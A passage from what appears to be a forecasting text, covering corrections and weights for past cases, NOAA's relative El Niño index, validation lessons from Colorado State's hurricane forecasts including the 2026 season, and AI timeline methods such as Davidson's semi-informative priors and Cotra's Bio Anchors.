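$$y_{\text{corrected}} = y_{\text{old}} - (\hat b_{\text{old}} - \hat b_{\text{new}})\,x_{\text{old}}$$

In the first example, the old outcome was 6 and the effect fell from 2 to 0.5. Subtracting $1.5 \times 3$ from 6 gives 1.5, which is correct. Converting old prices into today's money is a correction of the same kind, although it usually involves multiplying instead of subtracting.

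A correction reduces the regime error as long as the estimated change has the right sign and is less than twice the true change, so the estimate doesn't have to be accurate. If the effect fell by 1.5 and the forecaster estimates a fall of 1, the corrected outcome is 3, and the error shrinks from 4.5 to 1.5. An estimated fall of 4 would give a corrected outcome of −6 and a larger error than no correction would.

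Correcting old cases and discounting them work well together. The forecaster who expected the sixteen old cases to be off by 5, give or take 5, gave them a share of 0.31 when only discounting, with an expected squared error of 17.3. If the forecaster first subtracts the expected 5, only the uncertainty remains, so $d^2$ falls from 50 to 25. The share then rises to 0.44 and the expected squared error falls to 13.9.

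The estimate of the new effect should preferably come from outside the case library. If it comes from the same four new cases, any error in the estimate carries over to every corrected old case, so the sixteen provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

### Measuring the driver so that its meaning stays the same

Sometimes an old relation appears to have changed because the same reading of the driver no longer represents the same conditions. Forecasters can then keep the old cases by measuring the driver differently. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, did this for El Niño in February 2026.

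NOAA's traditional index compared the surface temperature of one part of the central Pacific with its 30-year average. The oceans have warmed, so this average lags behind current conditions, and a reading of 2 °C represents less contrast with the surrounding tropics than it once did. As climate scientist Emily Becker explains in Geo News' *Record El Nino?* (2026), recent El Niños had weaker effects than expected from their ratings, while La Niñas, their cool counterpart, had stronger effects.

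The new index subtracts the warming of the tropics as a whole. L’Heureux, Tippett and colleagues, in *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events*, give the formula:

$$R = (N - T)\,\frac{\sigma_N}{\sigma_{N-T}}$$

- $N$ is the temperature of the central Pacific region compared with its 30-year average.
- $T$ is the same comparison for the whole tropical ocean, from 20°S to 20°N.
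- $\sigma_N$ and $\sigma_{N-T}$ are the standard deviations of $N$ and of the difference. Their ratio restores the variation lost by the subtraction, so that the old threshold of 0.5 °C still works.

The subtraction has a physical basis. Temperatures high in the tropical atmosphere are nearly uniform and follow the average surface temperature of the whole tropics. Rain clouds form where the surface is warm compared with the air far above it, so rainfall depends on how much warmer the central Pacific is than the rest of the tropics. L'Heureux and colleagues prefer this method to subtracting a fitted trend line because a trend line may not continue to fit in real time.

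The choice of index changes which past years look like the present one. The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA’s index* (2026) gives both sets of readings for August to October:

| Year | Traditional index (°C) | Relative index (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| 2015 | 2.02 | 1.80 |
| 2026 | 2.46 | 1.97 |

On the traditional index, 2026 was about 0.4 °C above both earlier events and had no close analogue. On the relative index, it was 0.1 °C below 1997, a difference small enough that later data revisions could change it.

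A good match still leaves a lot of uncertainty. After October, the relative index rose by 0.21 °C in 1997, 0.45 °C in 2015 and 0.76 °C in 1982. Adding those increases to the 2026 reading gives peaks of 2.18, 2.42 and 2.73 °C. Only the last would reach 2.5 °C, the level at which NOAA would call the event historic. On 12 November, NOAA put the chance of reaching that level at about 60%, according to Infobae's *El Niño alcanzó la segunda mayor intensidad desde 1950* (2026). Three past peaks can't replace the climate models and current ocean measurements that NOAA's forecasters also had.

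The new index also changed how NOAA classifies some past years. The National Weather Service's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026) lists three weak El Niño winters, including 2019–20, that no longer count as El Niños, and adds 1992–93 as a weak El Niño. The index value for the strong El Niño of 2023–24 fell from 2.1 to 1.5 °C. *New NOAA El Niño-Southern Oscillation Index Supports Drought Early Warning* (2026) reports that the winters of 2024–25 and 2025–26 were neutral on the old index but La Niñas on the new one. The 2025–26 winter brought drought to much of the southern United States, as a La Niña often does. A forecaster who used the old index to average neutral winters would have included both.

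There is modest evidence that the new relative index is a better driver. L'Heureux and colleagues found that it explained about 5 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in seasonal rainfall than the old index in parts of the southern United States and eastern Australia. For the first half of the year, however, forecasts of the new index were slightly less accurate than forecasts of the old one, because the subtraction removes a part of the signal that models predict well.

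Even when a driver is measured relative to a warming background, someone forecasting next winter's temperature still needs to account for the warming itself. The new index may also not keep the same meaning. L'Heureux and colleagues warn that it will need to be re-examined if the central Pacific and the wider tropics begin to warm at very different rates. NOAA still publishes the old index, according to the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-05* (2026), so forecasters can check whether their results depend on which index they use.

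### When an older regime deserves more weight

Windows and exponential discounting give recent cases more weight than old ones, which is reasonable when conditions change gradually and never return. A case's age is useful only because recent cases are more likely to come from the regime that will govern the target.

Han and Lin tested what happens when a forecaster uses similarity of regime directly. Their method works in four steps:

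1. For each past period, estimate how the outcome depended on the drivers, using mainly cases whose drivers were close to the target's.
2. Estimate the relation that will hold in the target period, using only earlier data.
3. Measure the distance between each past relation and the expected one, and give less weight to periods that are further away.
4. Within each period, give more weight to cases whose drivers are closer to the target's.

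Han and Lin used their method to forecast migration from counties in Georgia to other US counties in six half-year periods between 2016 and 2018. Its average squared error was 0.065, compared with 0.183 for a method that relied on the most recent periods, which came last in all six periods. Han and Lin's method often gave the largest weights to periods that were not adjacent to the target.

The test is stronger evidence against relying on recent cases than for the new method. Pooling all the past data in a simple regression gave an error of 0.072, and matching on drivers alone gave 0.071. Matching on drivers also beat the new method in the last three periods. On average, the methods ranked in the same order in Florida and Texas. The second step is the difficult one because the forecaster must predict which relation will hold before seeing any outcome from the target period.

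Sometimes that prediction is easy. If the apple grower's fans break down just before blossom, the years before the grower installed them become the best guide to a frosty spring, even though those years are the oldest in the table. The same reasoning applies when a temporary policy ends, or when a new technology restores a link that had disappeared, as AI might restore the one between population and economic growth. In each case the forecaster should be able to name the condition that has returned, because otherwise the claim that "this time resembles the older period" is as easy to misuse as any other choice of reference class.

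An older regime can also need more weight even though it hasn't returned. Pesaran and colleagues show that, with several breaks, the latest regime may not receive the highest weight, because errors in earlier regimes can cancel out. Suppose five old cases are 20 too high, twenty later ones are 10 too low, and five current ones are correct on average, with $s = 10$. The best weights are 5.4% for each of the oldest cases, 2.7% for each of the middle ones and 3.6% for each of the current ones. Each of the oldest cases gets the most weight because their errors offset those of the twenty middle cases.

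This reduces the expected squared error to 3.6, from 20 with the current cases alone. But it works only if the forecaster knows both errors well, and a forecaster who does can correct the old outcomes instead. Correcting all twenty-five and then weighting the thirty cases equally gives an expected squared error of 3.3, and it doesn't depend on two large errors continuing to cancel.

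## Checking the weights on real forecasts: Atlantic hurricane seasons

Every weighting rule has a setting to choose, such as a half-life or a bandwidth, and a forecaster who tries enough settings will find one that fits the past. To learn whether it also works on new cases, the forecaster must test it on outcomes that weren't used to choose it. Atlantic hurricane seasons provide a long record of such outcomes. A team at Colorado State University has forecast every season since 1984 and published a frank account of the forecasts that failed.

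### How to check a weighting scheme

Suppose a forecaster with forty past cases wants to know whether a ten-year half-life works better than equal weights.

1. Go back to an early date, say just after case 20, and hide everything later. Choose the drivers, the case library and the weights using only what people knew then. If the scheme needs next autumn's ocean temperature, use the temperature forecast issued at the time, since the real temperature came later.
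2. Forecast case 21, note the error, move forward one case and repeat until the record ends.
3. Forecast the same cases with equal weights, and again with the plain average of all earlier outcomes. A scheme that can't beat both isn't worth the trouble.
4. Count every scheme tried, including the abandoned ones.
5. From now on, publish each forecast before the outcome and keep them all.

The usual score is the share of a benchmark's mean squared error (MSE) that the forecast removes:

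$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE of the forecast}}{\text{MSE of the benchmark}}$$

A forecast's measured skill depends heavily on the benchmark. Klotzbach, Saunders and colleagues (2017), in *North Atlantic Seasonal Hurricane Prediction*, scored the forecasts that three groups issued between 2003 and 2014. The best April forecasts of the number of named storms had a skill of about 40% against the 1951–2000 average and about zero against the average of the previous ten seasons. The older average was easy to beat because storm counts had risen. The rise was partly due to better observation, which was finding more weak storms, as Klotzbach and Gray (2011) note in *Qualitative Discussion of Atlantic Basin Seasonal Hurricane Activity for 2012*. For hurricanes and for the total energy of the season's storms, the best skill was 10–20% in April, 20–30% in June and 40–60% in August. These figures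 slightly overstate skill, because each comes from whichever group turned out to be best on that measure.

Many forecasters test their equations with a shortcut called leave-one-out cross-validation. They remove each year in turn, fit the equation to the others, and predict the missing year. The shortcut fails if they chose their drivers by looking at all the years. DelSole (2010), in *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction*, shows this with the Indian monsoon. He mapped where ocean temperatures had correlated with monsoon rainfall and turned two of these maps into drivers. The equation explained 74% of the variation in rainfall from 1950 to 1989 and also did well in cross-validation. Its forecasts for 1990 to 2006, which he had held back, had a correlation of −0.12 with rainfall.

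DelSole then generated 200 series of random numbers and kept the one that best matched 57 years of rainfall. Its correlation was 0.38, and cross-validation was still biased in its favour, because each withheld year had already been used to select the series. To avoid this bias, the forecaster has to repeat the entire search for each test year, with that year's data removed.

The number of schemes tried matters for the same reason. If each of 20 useless schemes has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Trying five half-lives on four case libraries makes 20 schemes. Their results would be correlated, so the real chance is lower than 64% but well above 5%.

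### Twenty years of December forecasts

The Colorado State team, founded by the meteorologist William Gray, used to issue its first forecast for each hurricane season in early December, six months before the season began. It tried three schemes for this forecast, one after another.

| Scheme | Hindcast years | Accuracy in hindcasts | Real-time years | Accuracy in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
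| First | 1950–1990 | 40–58% of variance explained | 1992–2001 | No skill |
| Second | 1950–2001 | Correlation of 0.79 | 2002–2011 | Correlation of 0.13 |
| Third | 1950–2007 | Similar to the second | 2008–2011 | No skill |

The first scheme relied on rainfall in West Africa and on winds in the stratosphere above the equator, which switch between easterly and westerly every year or so. The rainfall relation looked strong. In the original comparison, reported in the 2017 review by Klotzbach and colleagues, the seasons after the ten wettest autumns around the Gulf of Guinea averaged 7.2 days of major hurricanes (those with sustained winds of at least 111 miles per hour), while those after the ten driest averaged 3.6. In cross-validated hindcasts, the scheme explained 40% of the variance in the number of named storms and 58% in the number of major hurricanes, with other measures in between.

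After ten real-time forecasts showed no skill, the team dropped African rainfall, gave the stratospheric winds less weight, and added El Niño and several pressure patterns over the northern hemisphere. This second scheme predicted an index that averages six measures of a season's activity. The third scheme used fewer drivers and could be judged on only four years of forecasts.

The second scheme's decline is too large to attribute to bad luck in the real-time years. Its correlations, 0.79 over 52 years and 0.13 over 10, differ by about 2.3 standard errors by the $z$ formula used earlier. The 0.79 was probably also too high. It implies that the scheme explained 62% of the variance, whereas Klotzbach and Gray (2004), who introduced it, reported at most about 50% in cross-validation.

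Klotzbach and Gray then pooled the forecasts from all three schemes into one record, instead of starting a new record with each new method, as forecasters often do. Over 20 years the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.04. The 95% interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.47, so the forecasts may have had a little real skill. But if they had truly explained half the variance, a 20-year correlation this low would occur less than one time in 1,000.

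In December 2011 the team stopped publishing numerical forecasts at that range. Instead, it offered four scenarios for 2012, with activity of about 180, 140, 75 and 40 on the same index and probabilities of 15%, 45%, 30% and 10%. The index averaged 100 over 1950–2000. The scenarios give an expected value of about 117, so forecasts in the new format can also build up a track record.

### Broken relations or too much searching

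Klotzbach and Gray blamed the failure on relationships that had worked for decades and then stopped. They admitted they had no good explanation for the first scheme's failure, except that it could not account for a shift in 1995, when the North Atlantic entered a warmer phase with more hurricanes. They did not think human influence on the climate was involved. They added that nobody could predict El Niño nine to twelve months ahead.

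Alternatively, the relations may never have been as strong as they looked. DelSole names Klotzbach and Gray's hurricane forecasts as an example of screening, or choosing drivers because they correlate strongly with the outcome. Klotzbach and Gray reported in their 2004 paper that they arrived at the second scheme's drivers through "much experimentation".

The 1995 shift could explain why the first scheme failed, but it doesn't help much to explain the other failures. The second scheme's hindcasts included seven seasons after the shift, and the third's included thirteen, so a problem caused by the shift should have shown up before the real-time forecasts began. For a shift to explain the later failures, another one would have had to happen just as each new scheme went into use. Over-searching would produce failures at exactly that point, because the luck that helps a driver get selected doesn't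 continue past the hindcast years.

The hindcasts were also suspiciously good. WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado State's researchers now estimate that the atmospheric and oceanic conditions in their models explain 50–60% of the year-to-year variation in hurricane activity. The December hindcasts explained nearly as much, even though they came many months earlier and lacked a usable forecast of El Niño, one of the strongest influences on a season.

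A third possibility for the first scheme is that the measurement of rainfall changed while its relation to hurricanes survived. Klotzbach and Gray mention major problems with the collection of West African rainfall data since 1995. A wet West African monsoon still has a plausible link to an active hurricane season in the same year. The December scheme relied on a much less direct link, from autumn rain to hurricanes the following year.

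Over-searching probably explains most of the failure of the second and third schemes, while the first may have suffered from all three problems. Looking for drivers that fit recent years better would make sense if the relations had broken, but if searching was the cause, each new search risked repeating the mistake. The team's June and August forecasts, by contrast, have shown real-time skill since 1984. Forecasters also searched for the drivers used in those forecasts, but the true relations are stronger close to the season, so luck accounts for less of what a search finds.

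By 2017, Klotzbach and colleagues were recommending tests on more than a century of data, partly to avoid the pitfalls of screening. But they still described the failed drivers as evidence of a climate that keeps changing. *Artificial Skill and Validation in Meteorological Forecasting*, which tested regression methods on deliberately contaminated data, concluded that most studies of its type need samples of more than 100. The December schemes had 41 to 58 years of data.

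### The April 2026 forecast

The team now issues its first numerical forecast in April. Its main measure is *accumulated cyclone energy* (ACE), which adds up the squared maximum wind speed of every named storm at six-hour intervals, so strong and long-lived storms count most. The average for 1991–2020 is 123.

For the 2026 season, Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Range Forecast of Atlantic Seasonal Hurricane Activity and Landfall Strike Probability*, looked for past years with a moderate to strong El Niño and a fairly warm tropical Atlantic, and chose four. El Niño strengthens *wind shear* over the Atlantic. This change in wind with height tears developing storms apart, while warm water helps them grow. The researchers matched on both observed conditions and those expected for August to October, so their choice of analogues depended on other forecasts.

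The team weighted the four equally. The last column shows the result of using a ten-year half-life instead, so that a season from 2016 counts half as much as one from 2026.

| Year | ACE | Equal weights | Weights with a ten-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 83.3 | 25% | 13.6% |
| 2009 | 52.6 | 25% | 16.8% |
| 2015 | 62.7 | 25% | 25.4% |
| 2023 | 148.2 | 25% | 44.2% |
| Forecast | | 86.7 | 101.6 |

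The half-life raises the forecast by 15 and lowers the effective number of cases from 4 to 3.3. Nearly all of the increase comes from 2023, which is both the most recent year and by far the most active. This may be reasonable if something has changed since 2006 to make El Niño seasons stormier. But 2023 is the only one of the four cases that would support that idea, so the forecaster would be using 2023 to justify a half-life that gives that year more weight.

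The four seasons also vary so much that the difference means little. Their standard deviation is 43, so the standard error of their average is about 21. WLRN's *Hurricane season outlook calls for below-normal activity as El Nino looms* (2026) quotes Klotzbach as saying that the "large spread" among the analogue years reflected how uncertain an April forecast is.

Besides analogues, the team used a regression on conditions from January to March and three hybrid forecasts, which put a weather centre's predictions of August ocean temperatures into a statistical formula.

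| Method | ACE |
|---|---|
| Regression | 135 |
| Hybrid with the European Centre's model | 89 |
| Hybrid with the UK Met Office's model | 80 |
| Hybrid with the Italian centre CMCC's model | 93 |
| Analogue years | 87 |
| Average of the five | 97 |
| Published forecast | 90 |

Klotzbach and colleagues favoured the other methods over the regression because a moderate to strong El Niño was fairly likely. One of the regression's drivers, the temperature of the western Pacific in February and March, shows why this was sensible. Warm water there usually strengthens the winds that hold El Niño back, so the regression predicts a busier hurricane season when that water is warm. In 2026 it was 1.9 standard deviations warmer than average, which pushed the forecast up even though NOAA already gave an 80% chance of El Niño by the peak of the season. An indirect clue to El Niño deserves little weight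 once a direct forecast of El Niño contradicts it.

Giving the regression about 6% of the weight and dividing the rest equally would produce the published 90, although the team adjusted its forecast by judgment and didn't use explicit weights. A mechanical rule could have moved the forecast in the opposite direction. The three hybrids rely on the same two drivers, so a forecaster might merge them into one, as with the ten rail forecasts from a single consultancy. The average of the three remaining methods would then be 103.

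The team put the chance of a total between 49 and 141 at 68%. That range includes the forecasts from the regression, every hybrid and both versions of the analogue method.

### How the season turned out

The 2026 season ended with an ACE of 20, or 16% of average, the lowest total since 1983. WLRN reports that only one storm became a hurricane, the fewest since 1925. An exceptionally strong El Niño produced record wind shear over much of the western tropical Atlantic and the Caribbean.

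Every forecast was too high, including the team's later ones, which used more information. The tropical Atlantic had cooled by the June update, so Colorado State University looked for years with a moderate to strong El Niño and near-average water temperatures in the tropical Atlantic. It dropped 2006 and 2023, kept 2009 and 2015, and added 1957, 1965, 1987 and 1997. These six years averaged 59.

| Forecast | ACE | Too high by |
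|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona, April | 155 | 135 |
| Colorado State's regression, April | 135 | 115 |
| 1991–2020 average | 123 | 103 |
| April analogues, ten-year half-life | 102 | 82 |
| Colorado State, April | 90 | 70 |
| April analogues, equal weights | 87 | 67 |
| Colorado State, June | 70 | 50 |
| June analogues, equal weights | 59 | 39 |
| June analogues, ten-year half-life | 55 | 35 |
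| Colorado State, August | about 50 | about 30 |

Equal weights did better than the half-life in April but worse in June. Both results come from the same season, so the choice of month determines which method looks better. The half-life had opposite effects because the most recent April analogue was the most active, while the two most recent June analogues were on average slightly quieter than the other four.

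Changing the case library affected the forecast more than changing the weights. Moving from the April years to the June years lowered the equally weighted forecast by 27, while the half-life shifted forecasts by 15 and 4. The June years gave a better forecast, but the choice of those years deserves only partial credit because it rested on a worse guess about the ocean. The Atlantic ended up well above its average temperature at the peak of the season, which was closer to the April description than the June one.

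No set of weights could have made either forecast low enough, because a weighted average can't fall below its lowest case, which was 52.6 in April and 34.4 in June. A forecaster could get lower only by adding a quieter season to the library or by extrapolating from the strength of the wind shear. In April the European Centre's model was already predicting more shear than in any year since 1981 except 2015. A rule that gives 2015 most of the weight on that basis is a hindcast, since nobody would be proposing it if 2026 had turned out like 2023.

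A method can do fairly well in validation and still miss by a lot, as the highest forecast in the table did. In *Forecast of the 2026 Hurricane Activities over the North Atlantic*, Davis and Zeng (2026) of the University of Arizona fed the European Centre's seasonal forecasts into a random forest. They reported an average validation error of 33, against 42 for a forecast that repeats the average of the last five years. For 2026 they gave a 69% chance of a total between 114 and 196. Their forecast missed by 135, about four times the average validation error, but a single miss of that size doesn't prove that the method is worse than the five-year average.

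### How many seasons it takes

A simple way to compare two schemes is to count how often each comes closer to the outcome. DelSole and Tippett (2016) suggest drawing the count as a path that steps up when the first forecast is closer and down when the second is. If the two are equally good, each step is like a fair coin toss. According to DelSole, the lead after $N$ forecasts then has a 95% chance of being within roughly $\pm 2\sqrt{N}$. After 25 seasons, one scheme would need to lead by more than 10 to fall outside that range, for example by being closer in 18 seasons and farther away in 7.

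A modest advantage takes a very long time to show up this way. If the better scheme wins 60% of the time, its expected lead after $N$ seasons is $0.2N$, which doesn't reach $2\sqrt{N}$ until season 100. A scheme that wins 70% of the time needs about 25 seasons. Two half-lives that usually give similar forecasts are unlikely to differ by even that much, so most forecasters won't be able to tell from the record which is better and will have to choose for other reasons.

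Counting wins ignores the size of the errors, which can matter too. In 2025 Colorado State's first forecast, issued in April, was an ACE of 155, and the actual total was about 133, according to WLRN's *Hurricane expert breaks down factors behind unusual tropical season* (2025). Klotzbach thought the team's ACE forecasts had done "pretty well" that year. The long-run average of 123 was closer than the April forecast, but the team's later revision to 140 was closer still. In 2026 the April forecast beat the average. Each therefore has one win over these two seasons, but the April forecasts' total squared error was about half that of the average, because they beat it by much more in 2026 than they lost to it by in 2025.

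### Warning signs for a reviewer

Someone who has to judge a forecast built on past cases can look for the following signs. Most of them apply to any subject.

- The accuracy figure mixes hindcasts with real-time forecasts. Colorado State's April regression has a correlation of 0.67 with outcomes from 1979 to 2025, but the team used it in real time for only the last three of those 47 seasons. It did well in two and forecast far too much activity in 2024.
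- The forecaster chose the drivers on the full record and cross-validated only the equation.
- Nobody can say how many drivers, libraries and half-lives came before the published version.
- There are too many drivers for the number of cases. DelSole suggests a limit of about one for every ten independent cases. By that standard, four analogue years can't support even one estimated driver weight, and the weights have to come from outside knowledge.
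- The hindcasts are more accurate than the known causes could allow.
- The benchmark is an old fixed average, although the general level of outcomes has since moved.
- The half-life has no justification beyond the result it gives. The reviewer should ask for the forecast at half and double the chosen value. For the April analogues, a five-year half-life gives 118 and a twenty-year half-life gives 94.
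- One case carries the forecast. Without 2023, the April forecast with a ten-year half-life falls from 102 to 65.
- The target's drivers lie at or beyond the edge of the case library, and the method can only average.
- The record starts again whenever the method changes. The reviewer should ask for one score covering every forecast the team has issued, whatever method it was using at the time.
- The published ranges have no record of their own. Outcomes should fall inside a 68% range about two times in three. A forecaster whose outcomes do so much less often is overconfident, and one whose outcomes almost always do could give narrower ranges.

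## AI timelines from past inventions and from research inputs

Hurricane forecasters learn every autumn how well their weights worked, but people forecasting when AI will match humans at nearly all mental work have no earlier outcome of that kind to learn from. They have instead used the record of other ambitious inventions and the growth of inputs to AI research, especially training compute.

### A starting probability from past inventions

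In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much effort went into the field and that it hasn't yet succeeded. Success means *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Davidson defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and for no more money.

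The simplest approach treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success on the next trial after $n$ failures is $1/(n+2)$. After 64 failed years, this gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

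Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*, $p$, based on several reference classes. In his preferred version, the chances after $n$ failures are

$$\text{next trial: } \frac{1}{1/p+n} \qquad\qquad \text{next } k \text{ trials: } \frac{k}{1/p+n+k-1}$$

With $p = 1/300$ and 70 failed years, the chance of success is 1/370 in the next year and 10/379, or 2.6%, over the next ten years. The 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, because a long wait was already expected, so the forecast depends mainly on $p$.

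| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies in development in 2020 | Ten projects, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
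| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant, but it contains only successes. Its median of 75 years implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 if taken at face value. He chose 1/300 partly to allow for the failures missing from his list, which he had not counted. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubted that solving one is much like building AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

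### When to start counting failures

Failures count only if success was possible at the time. Davidson started counting failures in 1956 but also tried starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable. If AGI needs that much computing power, the failures of the 1960s are weak evidence about today's chances.

Someone could also argue that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. Davidson objected that a year in ancient times contained far less technological progress than a modern one. He therefore weighted the early years by their estimated progress, which turned nearly 7,000 years before 1956 into only 139 trials. Applying his formula at the end of 2026 gives these chances for the next ten years:

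| First-trial probability | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 5000 BC, weighted by progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 11.8% | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The start date affects the forecast a lot if the forecaster thought AGI would be easy, and hardly at all if they thought it would take centuries.

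A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, called the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" has no clear meaning or sensible probability. Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need. He also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These make early success much less likely, but with the chance of success within the first 100 years held fixed, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%.

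A more serious weakness is that the method ignores how good AI has become. A year in which AI systems improve enormously without reaching AGI counts as one more failure and lowers the forecast. Davidson warned in 2021 that ignoring AI's current abilities made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of the time were far from AGI. By 2026 the same omission could easily make them too low.

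### Choosing a trial means choosing a driver

If each calendar year is a trial, a year with a lot of research counts the same as a year with little. Davidson also tried treating each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far as a trial. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. Judging by published papers, AI research had grown by about 11% a year, so each of its years counts as about 2.5 ordinary ones. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40 new trials. With $p = 1/300$, the chance of AGI by 2036 is $40/(300+159+39)$, or 8%, compared with 4% when each calendar year is a trial.

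Davidson's third driver was the compute used in the largest training run. To compare compute with research, he used an OpenAI study of an image-recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given score 44-fold (about 5.5 halvings), while the total amount of research roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. He estimated a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if a company spent $100 million on a training run by then, and 13% if it spent $100 billion. Including estimates based on the human brain and evolution, some with a later start date, raised his central figure to 15%.

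| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In 2021, Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He gave each driver an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible.

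Compute grew faster than Davidson assumed in his lower scenario, the $100 million one. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* quotes an estimate that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Measured in doublings, companies had completed about three-quarters of the growth that the scenario allowed for the whole period to 2036. Davidson's rule treats all those doublings as failed trials, however much the models improved.

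Researcher-years have become harder to count. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, and that the company had analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. A forecaster who counts only human researchers would miss this work, and one who extends the old headcount trend would be using a measure that now covers less of the research effort.

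### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based her forecast mainly on compute. In her 2020 report, known as "Bio Anchors", she estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform society, and when a developer could afford it.

The biological anchors are guesses at the first number. Suppose the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so a person's brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations as they grow up and learn. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed about $10^{41}$ operations. She spread her probability over several anchors, including some based on the size of the brain and the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn.

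Cotra estimated the second number by projecting spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress means improvements that let developers reach the same result with less compute. Together, the three determine *effective compute*, the number of operations multiplied by how much each one achieves relative to a chosen base year. If developers use three times as many operations and each achieves twice as much, effective compute grows sixfold. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s.

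*Bio Anchors* summarizes the main objections of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the method was fundamentally wrong. He saw no reason why the amount of computation used by the brain or evolution should indicate how much an AI needs, since an AI would use it differently. He also expected progress to come from new approaches that cannot be modeled as steady improvements in efficiency. Because many people would be looking for such approaches, he thought AI would arrive earlier than Cotra forecast.

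### What the retrospectives found

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions with data collected by Epoch AI. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) used that comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to explain why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late. The forecast in the first row of the table is the growth implied by the other two rows.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Epoch AI's figure |
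|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander describes AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute away from 2020. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold every year, closing that gap would take about 22 years, and if it grew 10.7-fold, about 12. Most of the difference comes from algorithmic efficiency, since correcting that figure alone gives about 13 years. Cotra's dates were later than this simple calculation suggests, partly because her growth rates weren't constant.

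Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from the same image-recognition study that Davidson used. In that study the compute needed had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra reasoned that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities a transformative AI would need, so she assumed slower progress. But researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on that test, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of her error came from the study and one-third from her adjustment. She had said that she spent less time on this part than on any other.

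The same study's finding that algorithmic progress was slow pushed AGI further away in Cotra's forecast but raised Davidson's estimates, because it made compute look more valuable relative to research. If he had treated one doubling of research as worth ten doublings of compute instead of five, his 7% and 13% would have been 4.4% and 8.1%.

Davidson later extended the model to include AI speeding up its own development. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into this version, the predicted date moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the approach was sound and one input was wrong. But the new date was calculated with hindsight and can't be checked until 2030. Its agreement with what many people in the field now expect adds little evidence, because they have seen the same rapid progress that went into the recalculation.

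Developers passed the $10^{24}$ operations of a human upbringing by 2023 without producing AGI, although that anchor was only meant to mark a point by which AGI would be as likely as not. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that two bad estimates don't become evidence by cancelling. Over 90% of the evolutionary total comes from nematodes, a group of tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how much compute an AI needs. Such an error is a reason to doubt the other anchors too. The objection is fair, but the anchors matter less than they seem to, because at recent growth rates a tenfold error shifts the date by only about a year.

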